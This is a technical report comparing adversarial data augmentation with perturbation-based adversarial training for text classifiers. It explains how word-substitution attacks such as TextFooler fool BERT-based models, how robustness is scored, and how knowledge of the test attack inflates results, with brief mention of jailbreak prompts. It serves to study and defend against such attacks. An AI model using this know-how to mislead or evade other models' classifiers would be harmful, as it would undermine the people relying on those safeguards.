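# Comparing adversarial data augmentation with perturbation-based adversarial training when the augmentation knows the test attack

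## Two ways to train against attacks, and how robustness is scored

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to mislead by training it on inputs chosen to mislead it. Researchers developed these methods for image classifiers in the 2010s and then adapted them to text, and the name came to cover two different practices. Some developers run an attack on their training data, collect the altered texts that fool the model, and add them to the training set. Others shift the numbers the model uses to represent each word in whatever direction raises its error most, and train it to answer correctly anyway, without ever producing an altered text.

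Papers regularly rank adversarial data augmentation against perturbation-based adversarial training by attacking both trained models and counting how many answers remain correct. If the test attack also generated the extra training data, or is closely related to the attack that did, the ranking reflects both how well each method works in general and how much information about the test was available to one of them during training. Separating these two effects requires precise terms.

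### Adversarial examples in text

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a software library of that name for attacking text models, shows how changing one word can reverse a classifier's output. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the rating to negative with 100% confidence. The classifier used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by present standards.

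The second review is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misclassifies it although its correct label has not changed. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the library's documentation, traces the idea to 2013 research on image recognition and illustrates it with a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after someone adds noise too faint to see. Text has no real counterpart to invisible noise because a reader can see any changed word, so researchers instead look for changes that keep the text similar to the original. Some attacks change a few characters, as a typo would, so that the text looks nearly the same. Others change words but keep the meaning, as in the review.

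Keeping the meaning is the hard part. A valid adversarial example is one that could exist in the real domain (here, a readable sentence) and that keeps its original label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the attack that turned "perfect" into "spotless", and wrote the requirement as two conditions on an original text $X$, an altered text $X_{adv}$ and a classifier $F$:

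$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

An attack succeeds only if the prediction changes and a similarity score between the two texts stays above a threshold. The score approximates a human reader's judgment, sometimes poorly. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) found that TextFooler's rules let it replace "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review, so a classifier that labels the edited review negative is correct.

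### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split a text attack into four parts. In TextFooler's case, with the five-word review as input, they are:

- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded. Here it succeeds as soon as the classifier stops answering "positive".
- a transformation, which proposes changes. TextFooler looks up each word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and drops any whose similarity to the original word is below 0.7.
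- constraints, which reject bad proposals. TextFooler leaves function words such as "by" and "the" alone, requires the same part of speech, and compares the whole sentence before and after with a separate language model.
- a search method, which decides what to try and in what order.

The first of these rarely varies in classification. The transformation amounts to a list of substitutions. This list and the constraints together determine the attack space, which is the set of altered inputs available to an attack. The search procedure then picks one input from this set.

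The number of altered texts available to an attack grows exponentially with text length. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) gives the number as $(M+1)^N - 1$ for a text of $N$ words with $M$ substitutes each. TextFooler may change three words in the review, so with 50 substitutes for each there are 132,650 altered reviews before the other constraints apply. If at most one word in ten may change, rounded up, only one swap is allowed and 150 candidates remain. Texts in IMDB, a film-review dataset, average 242 words, and Ivgi and Berant estimate about $2 \times 10^{64}$ altered versions of each review, even with strict constraints and fewer than four synonyms per replaceable word.

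There are too many combinations of substitutions to try them all, so TextFooler changes one word at a time. It first ranks the words by importance, measured by how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls when that word alone is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it tries every permitted substitute. If any of them flip the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word. The attacker needs only the model's predicted labels and confidence scores. On a dataset of short film reviews, Jin and colleagues used this method to cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words.

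Because the parts of an attack are interchangeable, two attacks with different names can still do mostly the same things to a text, which matters when comparing defences. In Morris and colleagues' catalogue of 16 published attacks, for example, TextFooler and an older genetic-algorithm attack take their substitutes from the same kind of synonym vectors but differ in constraints and search.

### Adversarial data augmentation

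The first way to train against attacks is adversarial data augmentation (ADA), which means running an attack on the training data and adding the resulting examples, with their original labels, to the training set.

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary reviews.
2. Attack each training review with, say, TextFooler.
3. Where the attack succeeds, keep the altered text and give it the label of the original. "Spotless performance by the actor" goes in as positive.
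4. Train a new classifier on the old and new reviews together.

Jin and colleagues did this with their short film reviews and then ran TextFooler against the retrained BERT. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. This modest gain was measured on a seen attack, meaning a test attack that the developers also used in training or tuning the defence. The experiment had no held-out attack, one used for neither training nor tuning, for comparison.

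Ivgi and Berant call this recipe offline augmentation, because the attack runs once, against a fixed model. Its weakness is that the added examples exploit the first classifier's mistakes, while the second classifier will have its own. Online augmentation addresses this by attacking the current model at every training step. In their version, half of each batch consists of ordinary examples and half of fresh adversarial ones. They compared the two methods on IMDB using their own attack, a best-first search that can back out of unpromising swaps. Offline augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 54.3%, and online augmentation raised it to 78.9%. Here too the test included the attack used in training. Offline training took 60 times as long as ordinary training, and online training took about 270 times as long.

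Yoo and Qi chose a middle course. They regenerate the adversarial examples before each epoch (one pass through the training data) and attack only enough reviews to add a fifth of the dataset's size. Part of their reason is mundane. Attacks of this kind run extra neural networks to check similarity, and those compete with the model in training for memory on the same chip. They write the objective as

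$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y) \,\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ and $y$ for a text and its label drawn from the data $D$, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows with the model's error), and $A$ for the attack. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversarial examples count, and Yoo and Qi leave it at 1. The attack $A$ stands inside the objective. Change it, and the model trains on different texts.

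This also separates ADA from ordinary data augmentation, such as adding mirrored copies of photographs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary augmentation uses no knowledge of the model. An attack, by contrast, queries the model to find where it is weak.

### Perturbation-based adversarial training

The standard form of the second way, perturbation-based adversarial training, comes from work on images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) posed robust training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change to an input that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters to make that worst-case loss small. They wanted a guarantee against a whole class of attacks rather than a separate defense against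 each known attack.

They used projected gradient descent for the inner problem. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss most. The algorithm takes a step in that direction and, if the result is outside the allowed set, moves it to the nearest point in the set (the projection). It then repeats the process.

With images, whatever this search finds is itself an image that can be submitted to the classifier. The attack in training and the attack in the test can therefore be the same procedure, which makes the difference between the two families of defence hard to see. Text is different because a word such as "perfect" can't be made one per cent larger. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) instead leaves the words unchanged and perturbs their embeddings. An embedding is the list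 of several hundred numbers that a language model first converts a word into, and those numbers can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

Perturbation-based adversarial training, then, is training on worst-case numerical perturbations of inputs or embeddings, found by gradient steps. The standard version for text is FreeLB, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*. If $X$ is the table of embeddings for the review, one row per word, and $\delta$ is a table of the same shape that holds the changes, the min-max objective reads

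$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, \max_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y) \,\right]$$

and each step of the inner search is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. Dividing $g$ by its size gives every step the same length, $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ brings $\delta$ back within the norm limit $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the similarity threshold above). The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so a single limit applies to the whole review. The method doesn't use any attack $A$. Its only assumptions about the attacker are the norm limit, step size and number of steps, which the developer sets.

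For single sentences from film reviews, Zhu and colleagues settled on a perturbation limit of 0.6 and two steps of 0.1. The two steps cover at most 0.2, but FreeLB starts from a random perturbation, which can make up the remaining distance to the limit.

FreeLB also uses computation more efficiently than plain projected gradient training. The plain method takes several gradient steps to find one bad perturbation, then trains only on that one. Each step also yields, with almost no extra computation, the gradient that would improve the parameters at that point. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the model once, so it trains on several perturbed versions of the review with about the computation needed to find them. Ivgi and Berant found that FreeLB took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training on IMDB, a small fraction of the time either form of augmentation took.

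These perturbed reviews usually match no text. A vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space of several hundred dimensions, and almost all of that space is empty. A gradient step moves the vector for "perfect" slightly, and it is unlikely to land exactly on the vector for "spotless" or any other word. The same step also shifts the vectors for "by" and "the", words that TextFooler never changes.

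Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a way to keep a classifier from overfitting, not as a defence, because the perturbed embedding "does not map to any word" and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues also aimed for better accuracy on ordinary test data, but they argued that their adversary is strictly stronger than one confined to real text, because it can make changes that no text can. That claim seems too strong, since it holds only if the norm limit is large enough to include the real substitutes as well. If "spotless" lies farther from "perfect" than the limit allows, training never reaches it.

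The method still gives some protection against word swaps. In Ivgi and Berant's IMDB experiments, FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 62.5% without training on any altered text.

### One name for both

The literature uses "adversarial training" for both families, so the term alone doesn't identify the method. Jin and colleagues and Morris and colleagues use it for training on the output of an attack, while Zhu and colleagues use it for training on perturbed embeddings. Yoo and Qi distinguish the two by calling the first "vanilla" adversarial training and everything done to embeddings non-vanilla. Ivgi and Berant classify FreeLB as "virtual adversarial training", a term that Miyato and colleagues had used more narrowly, for a variant that needs no labels.

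*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, distinguishes "adversarial data augmentation" from "adversarial training". This report follows that usage but calls the second "perturbation-based adversarial training". Adversarial data augmentation (ADA) always means training on finished examples from an attack, offline or online. The same division appears in work on large language models, where the finished examples are jailbreak prompts, texts written to get a model past its refusals.

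### Scoring robustness

The results repeatedly use four measures, which Li and colleagues define together. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change them. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds, so a lower figure means a more robust model. Query count is the average number of times the attack queries the model.

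TextAttack's documentation gives an example that tests an older type of classifier on 200 film reviews, using an attack that introduces typos. The classifier got 43 reviews wrong before the attack, so the attack skipped those and tried the other 157. It succeeded on 128 and failed on 29.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 157 of 200 | 78.5% |
| Attack success rate | 128 of 157 | 81.5% |
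| Accuracy under attack | 29 of 200 | 14.5% |
| Query count | average per attack | 32.7 |

The two percentages for robustness have different denominators. When both come from the same inputs, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. If a second classifier had a clean accuracy of 90% and the attack succeeded against it as often as against the first, its accuracy under attack would be 16.6%, two points higher, though it resists the attack no better. Defences usually change clean accuracy by less than this (FreeLB raised it from 93.4% to 93.9% on IMDB), so the effect is mostly small. But it can explain a narrow lead in accuracy under attack, so the attack success rate is worth checking too.

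Measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, as Ivgi and Berant note. A model is robust on a review only if it answers correctly for every text in the attack space, and no search covers the whole space, so a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. A better search, or the same search with more time, can only lower the measured accuracy.

The time an attack takes is usually measured in queries to the model. A high query count suggests that the model is hard to break, but the count also grows with the length of the text. Against undefended BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for short film reviews and 1,134 for IMDB's long ones. The count also depends on the search procedure, so query counts are a fair way to compare two defences only when the texts and the attack are the same. Many evaluations also limit the number of queries. Li and colleagues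 allow 50 per word, so an attack on "Perfect performance by the actor" would stop after 250. If the attack hasn't succeeded by then, the review counts as correctly classified, even if one more query would have changed the prediction.

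## What training examples reveal about the test attack

Augmentation adds an attack's output to the training set, and that output shows which edits the attack tends to make. Suppose a developer runs TextFooler on thousands of film reviews, and it often replaces "perfect" with "spotless". A classifier that trains on both versions with the same label learns that this swap doesn't change a review's sentiment. When the benchmark runs TextFooler on entirely different reviews, it makes many of the same swaps.

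Yoo and Qi observe that most earlier papers tested augmentation only against the attack used in training, and they call the resulting gains "hardly surprising". How much of such a gain comes from familiarity with that attack depends on what the training examples reveal about it.

### What an attack's output gives away

In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) ran four attacks on a review praising a film's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance", and the results are easy to tell apart.

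| Attack | What became of "blend of comedy and romance" | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | "blsend of comedy and romance" | The edits are typos inside single words |
| TextFooler | "mixtures of mockery and ballad" | Near neighbours replace words, and many are poor synonyms |
| BERT-Attack | "hybrid of satire and - defaulted" | The substitutes are a language model's guesses from context, and some break the sentence |
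| SCPN | "mixture of comedy and romance" | The attack rewrites the whole sentence, in this case as a question |

Training examples most directly reveal the attack's word substitutions, since each altered review shows a few entries from the attack's list next to the words they replaced. At Yoo and Qi's rate of a fifth of the dataset per epoch, training on 20,000 IMDB reviews for three epochs could include 12,000 altered ones. That is probably enough to show common words with many of their permitted substitutes.

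The attack's filters are harder to infer because the only evidence of them is edits missing from the examples. If no altered review changes "by" or "the", the attack may forbid those edits, or the search may have succeeded without them. Either way, the model isn't trained on edits to those words, and it won't face any at test time if the test attack forbids them.

The training examples also show where edits tend to fall, because a search that ranks words by their effect on the model's confidence will concentrate its edits on words that carry the sentiment.

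Finally, a model can also learn an attack's characteristic mistakes. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, describe a genetic-algorithm attack that changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". Augmentation would add the second sentence to the training set as a negative review. A model that learns to treat enthusiastic acting as a fault is a worse classifier, but it will score better if the test attack makes the same mistake, because the benchmark also labels such sentences negative.

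Classifiers can recognise these signatures. Asthana and colleagues collected 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers and trained other classifiers to identify them. The best detected altered texts with 91.7% accuracy. When choosing among eleven attacks and "no attack", they were right 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. These classifiers also had access to the attacked model's internal activations, which an ordinary defence wouldn't use in this way. Given only the text, a fine-tuned BERT still named the attack correctly 46% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) had earlier reported that a classifier could recover the attack algorithm, the model under attack and the attack's settings from adversarial examples.

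A detector can learn to recognize an attack from few examples. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on growing numbers of altered texts, and 100 were enough to detect DeepWordBug's typos with 95% accuracy. TextFooler's output was harder to detect, with accuracy at 74.6% after 100 examples and still improving noticeably up to about 4,000, which is also the number that Yoo and Qi's procedure adds on IMDB in one epoch.

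These results show that the examples contain information about the attack, but not that a sentiment classifier uses it, since nobody trains a sentiment classifier to name attacks. Wang and colleagues, however, also trained a general detector on the four attacks in the table and tested it on three others, where it still reached 84% to 96% accuracy. Attacks share many mistakes, so training on one attack gives some information about attacks that the developer has never run.

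### Knowing the space and knowing the search

Of the four kinds of information, substitutions, filters and the mistakes they let through belong to the attack space, while positions belong to the search procedure. Knowledge of the space stays useful to a defender for longer, because a synonym list is the same whichever model is under attack. TextFooler's choice of positions changes with the model, so what offline augmentation teaches about positions is partly out of date by the time of the test. If a model answered correctly on every text in the space, its developer wouldn't need to know anything about the search, because no search can leave the space.

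The space of substitutes also matters more to the attacker than the order in which words are visited, at least against an undefended model. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) attacked BERT on Yelp reviews using TextFooler's word ranking. The attack succeeded 33.7% of the time when the substitutes came from word vectors and 91.9% of the time when they came from HowNet, a database that describes words by their units of meaning. Visiting the words in random order lowered these rates to 29.9% and 72.3%. Changing the space therefore raised the success rate by about 58 points, while ranking the words raised it by about 4 points with word vectors and 20 with HowNet. The 20-point gain is still large. These figures measure how much each part helps an attacker, which may differ from how much a defender gains by knowing it.

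Yoo and colleagues made these measurements because papers that proposed a new search often changed the space as well, so it was impossible to tell which change had helped. Comparisons of defences have the same problem when a held-out attack differs from the training attack in both list and search, because either difference could explain a drop in robustness.

### Four levels of information

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes what a defender knows as a "knowledge set", the attacks about which the developer may use information. The defender has full knowledge if this set is identical to the set of test attacks, partial knowledge if the two sets partly overlap, and no knowledge if they have no attacks in common.

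These sets contain whole attacks. Comparing augmentation with perturbation-based training requires a finer scale, because a developer can know one part of an attack without the rest. This report uses four information levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. Nothing. A developer who runs FreeLB with its published settings, chosen without any attack, is at this level.
2. The constraints. The developer knows, for example, that the attack may change at most one word in ten and must leave function words alone.
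3. The substitution list. Together with the constraints this gives the whole attack space. Some defences in Li and colleagues' benchmark are built for this level. They train on the region of embedding space between a word and its listed synonyms, which takes a list but no search.
4. The whole attack, including its search. Augmentation with the test attack is always at this level.

A defence's level depends on everything its developer did before the test, including tuning. Dai and colleagues' definition covers any use of information about an attack to select a model, so perturbation-based training can reach a higher level without adding altered texts to its training data.

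In Li and colleagues' experiments, the better norm limit for FreeLB depended on the attack. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, but slightly lowered accuracy under BERT-Attack, from 43.6% to 42.5%. A developer who tuned the limit by running TextFooler would choose 1, and one who used BERT-Attack would choose 0.01. The number of gradient steps can also reflect knowledge of an attack. For a variant of FreeLB without a norm limit, clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30, so someone who never ran an attack would have had no reason to go past 5. Tuning on a separate development set doesn't solve this if the developer still runs the test attack on that set.

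### The seen-attack advantage

Comparing a defence's results on a seen attack and a held-out one can give a misleading measure of the value of knowing the test attack, because attacks differ in strength. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on IMDB with their own attack, A2T, whose success rate then fell from 42.9% to 12.7%. The success rate of TextFooler, a held-out attack that takes its substitutes from the same kind of word vectors, fell only from 85.0% to 66.0%. But the success rate of PSO, a held-out attack with a different word list and search method, fell from 43.8% to 16.5%, nearly as much as A2T's. PSO and A2T were about equally strong against the undefended model, while TextFooler was about twice as strong. At least some of the gap between A2T and TextFooler may therefore come from TextFooler's greater strength rather than from the model's training on A2T.

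A second defence that faces the same two attacks makes it possible to separate the two. Let $R$ stand for accuracy under attack, $A$ for augmentation and $P$ for perturbation-based training. The seen-attack advantage is the difference between two differences:

$$[R_A(\text{seen}) - R_P(\text{seen})] - [R_A(\text{held-out}) - R_P(\text{held-out})]$$

The first bracket is augmentation's lead on the attack it trained on, and the second is its lead on an attack it did not. To see why the subtraction helps, suppose that the accuracy of defence $D$ under attack $a$ is a simple sum,

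$$R_D(a) = g_D - s_a + k_{D,a}$$

where $g_D$ is the defence's general robustness, $s_a$ the strength of the attack, and $k_{D,a}$ the extra accuracy that $D$ owes to information about $a$. Within each bracket both defences face the same attack, so $s_a$ cancels. Subtracting the brackets then cancels $g_A - g_P$, which appears in both, along with any constant gap in clean accuracy. If $P$'s developer knew nothing about either attack and $A$'s developer knew only the seen one, all that remains is $k_{A,\text{seen}}$.

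In a hypothetical example, both models correctly classify ten film reviews, and the attack then makes exactly one permitted swap in each. Five of the swaps come from the seen list, which augmentation used in training, and five come from a new list.

| | Seen list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation resists | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Perturbation-based training resists | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
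| Augmentation's lead | +40 points | −20 points |

Augmentation leads perturbation-based adversarial training by 40 points on the seen list and trails it by 20 on the new list, so the seen-attack advantage is 40 − (−20) = 60 points. A benchmark that used only one of the lists would therefore rank the methods differently depending on which list it used.

Either effect can occur without the other. If augmentation had resisted four of the five new swaps, the advantage would have been 20 points, but augmentation would still have been the better defence on both lists. The advantage measures how much a lead depends on the choice of attack. It doesn't show which defence is better, so a paper needs to report all four scores as well.

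The simple sum can also fail. In another constructed case, augmentation scores 60% and perturbation-based training 40% on a weak seen attack, but they score 15% and 10% on a very strong held-out one. The lead shrinks from 20 points to 5, so the sum gives an advantage of 15 points. Yet augmentation gets 1.5 times as many correct answers as perturbation-based training on both attacks, and the lead may have shrunk only because both methods score so low on the stronger one.

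Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deal with this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* by dividing each model's accuracy by the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. Dai and colleagues use a similar ratio. If the best attainable accuracies in the example were 80% and 20%, augmentation would score 75 and its rival 50 on both attacks, so the advantage would be zero. This method requires training extra models on the held-out attack to measure the best attainable accuracy, and keeping those models out of the comparison.

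### Held-out attacks that are close relatives

The subtraction understates the advantage when the held-out attack resembles the seen one, and rescaling can't fix this. Augmentation with the seen attack then also helps against the held-out one, so $k_{A,\text{held-out}}$ is no longer zero, and the formula subtracts it from the quantity it should measure. If three of the five swaps on the new list in the constructed example were also on the seen list, augmentation would resist those three and, at its usual rate for unfamiliar words, two fifths of the other two. It would then resist 76% on average, a lead of 16 points, and the measured advantage would drop from 60 points to 24 although the model is the same.

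Image research has good evidence of this leakage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied classifiers that have to cope with noise, blur and similar damage. The damage is random rather than chosen by an adversary, but the leakage problem is the same. Researchers in that field already removed the exact test corruptions from their training data, but Mintun and colleagues found that this wasn't enough. Models trained on overlaid, shifted copies of images did much better on motion blur without having seen any, because overlaid copies look like blur.

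They then built a second benchmark from corruptions chosen to look unlike those in the standard one. It was about equally hard for an ordinary model, which had an error rate of 58.1% on the old benchmark and 57.7% on the new. Two augmentation methods that had tied on the old benchmark came apart on the new one:

| Training method | Error, standard benchmark | Error, dissimilar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
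| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (adds patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (mixes common image transforms) | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian's gain over ordinary training was 8.8 points on the benchmark it resembled but only 1.1 on the other, a difference of 7.7 points. For AugMix, the difference was 3.6 points. Several robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which supports the view that resemblance was responsible. A small amount of resemblance can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of two corruptions, error on one of them stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

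For text, *Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 2,818 ordinary examples plus 761 extra ones that carried attacks from one family, and compared it with a control that received the same number of extra examples unaltered. Several of the families insert a sentence that names one of the possible answers. Training on one of these families reduced the success of the others almost as much as its own, so the model had learned to discount that kind of sentence and not just one template. If a second insertion attack had been the held-out test, training on the test attack itself would have shown almost no advantage. Training on character noise had less effect, reducing that family's success by only 5.8 points and that of related Unicode attacks by 3.7.

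*destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla text classifiers, also reports that training on one attack lowers the success of others, and attributes this to changes the attacks share. Its published figures cover only adversarially trained models, with no undefended model tested under the same protocol, so the size of the gain is unknown. Transfer between attacks could mean that the model has become more robust in general, or that the attacks are so alike that training on one amounts to training on the other. Only a test on a less similar attack can distinguish these explanations.

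Attackers' and defenders' synonym lists can overlap heavily even when they are deliberately separated. Li and colleagues built the two lists from different word vectors, yet about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' list included 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

### Whether a defender may know the attack

Li and colleagues argue that no defence should have access to the attacker's list of synonyms. Real attackers don't have to keep to a benchmark's synonyms, so a defence that needs the list is solving an easier problem than the one it will face in use. Kang and colleagues make the same point about images, using the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts.

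The opposing argument is that the popular attacks are public, so a defender who ignored them would discard useful information. Asthana and colleagues assume that many attackers will use whatever public tool is convenient instead of writing their own. If they are right, a defender who knows about TextFooler knows about a likely threat. I find this persuasive for careless attackers but much less so for determined ones, because the toolkits that make an attack easy to run also make it easy to swap in another word list.

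Defenders of augmentation can also point to a partial precedent in image research, where adversarial training routinely uses the norm and radius of the test attack. The norm and radius define an attack space but not how the attack searches it, and the resulting claim is limited to that space. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formalize this reasoning in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They call a test attacker foreseen if every input available to it was also available to the attacker in training. In that case, the worst-case loss in the test can't exceed the worst-case loss over the training space. An unforeseen adversary has additional inputs to choose from, and a low loss on the training space doesn't guarantee a low loss on those inputs.

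Augmentation with TextFooler doesn't fit this argument well even when the spaces match. The guarantee concerns the worst case over the whole space, but TextFooler stops at its first success and leaves most of the space unexplored.

Relying on a known space can also mislead developers of image classifiers. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks that may change each pixel by a limited amount. Raising the limit from 8 to 32 increased the score on that type of attack from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the average score on six unforeseen attacks from 42.2 to 31.8. Clean accuracy also fell by 9 points, so some of the loss was general, but a developer who looked only at the seen attack would have counted the change as an improvement.

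So it seems wrong to call knowledge of the attack unfair in itself. A comparison becomes unfair when one developer has the knowledge and the other doesn't, and the paper then presents the result as a ranking of methods. Giving both the same information is one remedy, and testing both on a distant held-out attack is another. A score obtained with inside knowledge remains useful if the claim is no wider than the knowledge allows:

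| What the developer knew | What a high score can support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model resists this attack without preparation, and other attacks to the extent that the tests were varied |
| The constraints | The model resists attacks that obey these limits, for word lists like those tested |
| The substitution list | The model resists substitutions from this list, for searches as strong as those tested |
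| The whole attack | The model resists this attack in its published form |

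## Access to the attacker's synonym list

Some defences against word substitution train on their own synonym list, and their scores depend on how closely that list matches the attacker's. Li and colleagues measured this in 2021. Their benchmark barred every defence from using the attacker's list, but in a side experiment they gave the list to three of them. Accuracy under TextFooler rose by 11 to 16 points, putting all three clearly above FreeLB. The ban on the attacker's list did not remove two other advantages. Augmentation still trained on the output of an attack, and the researchers seem to have chosen the settings of their own perturbation-based method by looking at its accuracy under the test attacks.

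### A benchmark with separate lists

Before Li and colleagues' benchmark, the published scores of different defences were hardly comparable because each paper used its own synonyms, query budget and limit on changed words. Li and colleagues trained BERT with ten published defences and with FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB. They used two datasets, IMDB and AG News, which contains short news items in four categories. They drew 1,000 test items from each and attacked them with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes word swaps and typos.

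All the attacks had to obey the same limits:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original.
- Each word has at most 50 substitutes.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- It may query the model at most 50 times per word of text.

An average AG News item has 44 words, so an attack could change 13 of them and make 2,200 queries. An average IMDB review has 208 words by Li and colleagues' count, so an attack could change 20 of them and make 10,400 queries. They set the limits on substitutes and changed words by loosening them step by step against an undefended BERT until its accuracy had nearly levelled off.

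Any defence that needed synonyms had to use a list built from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The attackers' list came from counter-fitted vectors, which are GloVe-style vectors adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. BERT-Attack generates its own substitutes, so using separate lists matters mainly for the other two attacks.

The lists overlapped more than this suggests. The attacker's list included about 70% of the defenders' words and 73% of those words' synonyms. If words have roughly equal numbers of synonyms, about half of the swaps a defender trained on were also available to the attacker. Li and colleagues don't report the share of the attacker's swaps that the defender had covered, which would be more useful. If the attacker's list were twice as long as the defenders', that share would be about a quarter.

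Another rule concerned defences that run the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the answers. Li and colleagues averaged the copies' scores instead of taking a vote. This choice had a bigger effect than any synonym list. One of these defences, SAFER, kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Their explanation is that a greedy attack relies on small drops in confidence, and a near-unanimous vote barely changes until it flips. The higher accuracy with voting may therefore be due more to the attack's weakness than to the model's strength.

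These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| ADA | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA (ADA plus blends of examples) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K (plain projected gradient training) | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
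| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT (perturbation-based) | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT (perturbation-based) | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE (uses a list) | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC (uses a list) | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER (uses a list) | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK (hides random words) | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
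| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Clean accuracy varied much less, from 91.7% to 95.1% on AG News and from 87.8% to 93.2% on IMDB.

### How SAFER, DNE and ASCC use a list

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) train a classifier on sentences in which they replace each word with a random choice from up to 100 related words. At test time, they run the classifier on many such versions of the input and take the most common answer. They assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym table, which lets them prove that some predictions will stay the same under any attack that uses only synonyms from that table.

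The proof works with overlaps. Each word has a replacement set, and so does each of its synonyms. Let $q_x$ be the smallest share of its replacement set that word $x$ has in common with any one of its synonyms. If an attacker may change $R$ words, the share of random versions that receive a given label can move by at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}}$$

where the product runs over the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. The prediction is safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. Suppose an attacker may change two words, each with an overlap of 0.9. Then $q_X$ is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, and the correct label needs a lead of more than 38 percentage points.

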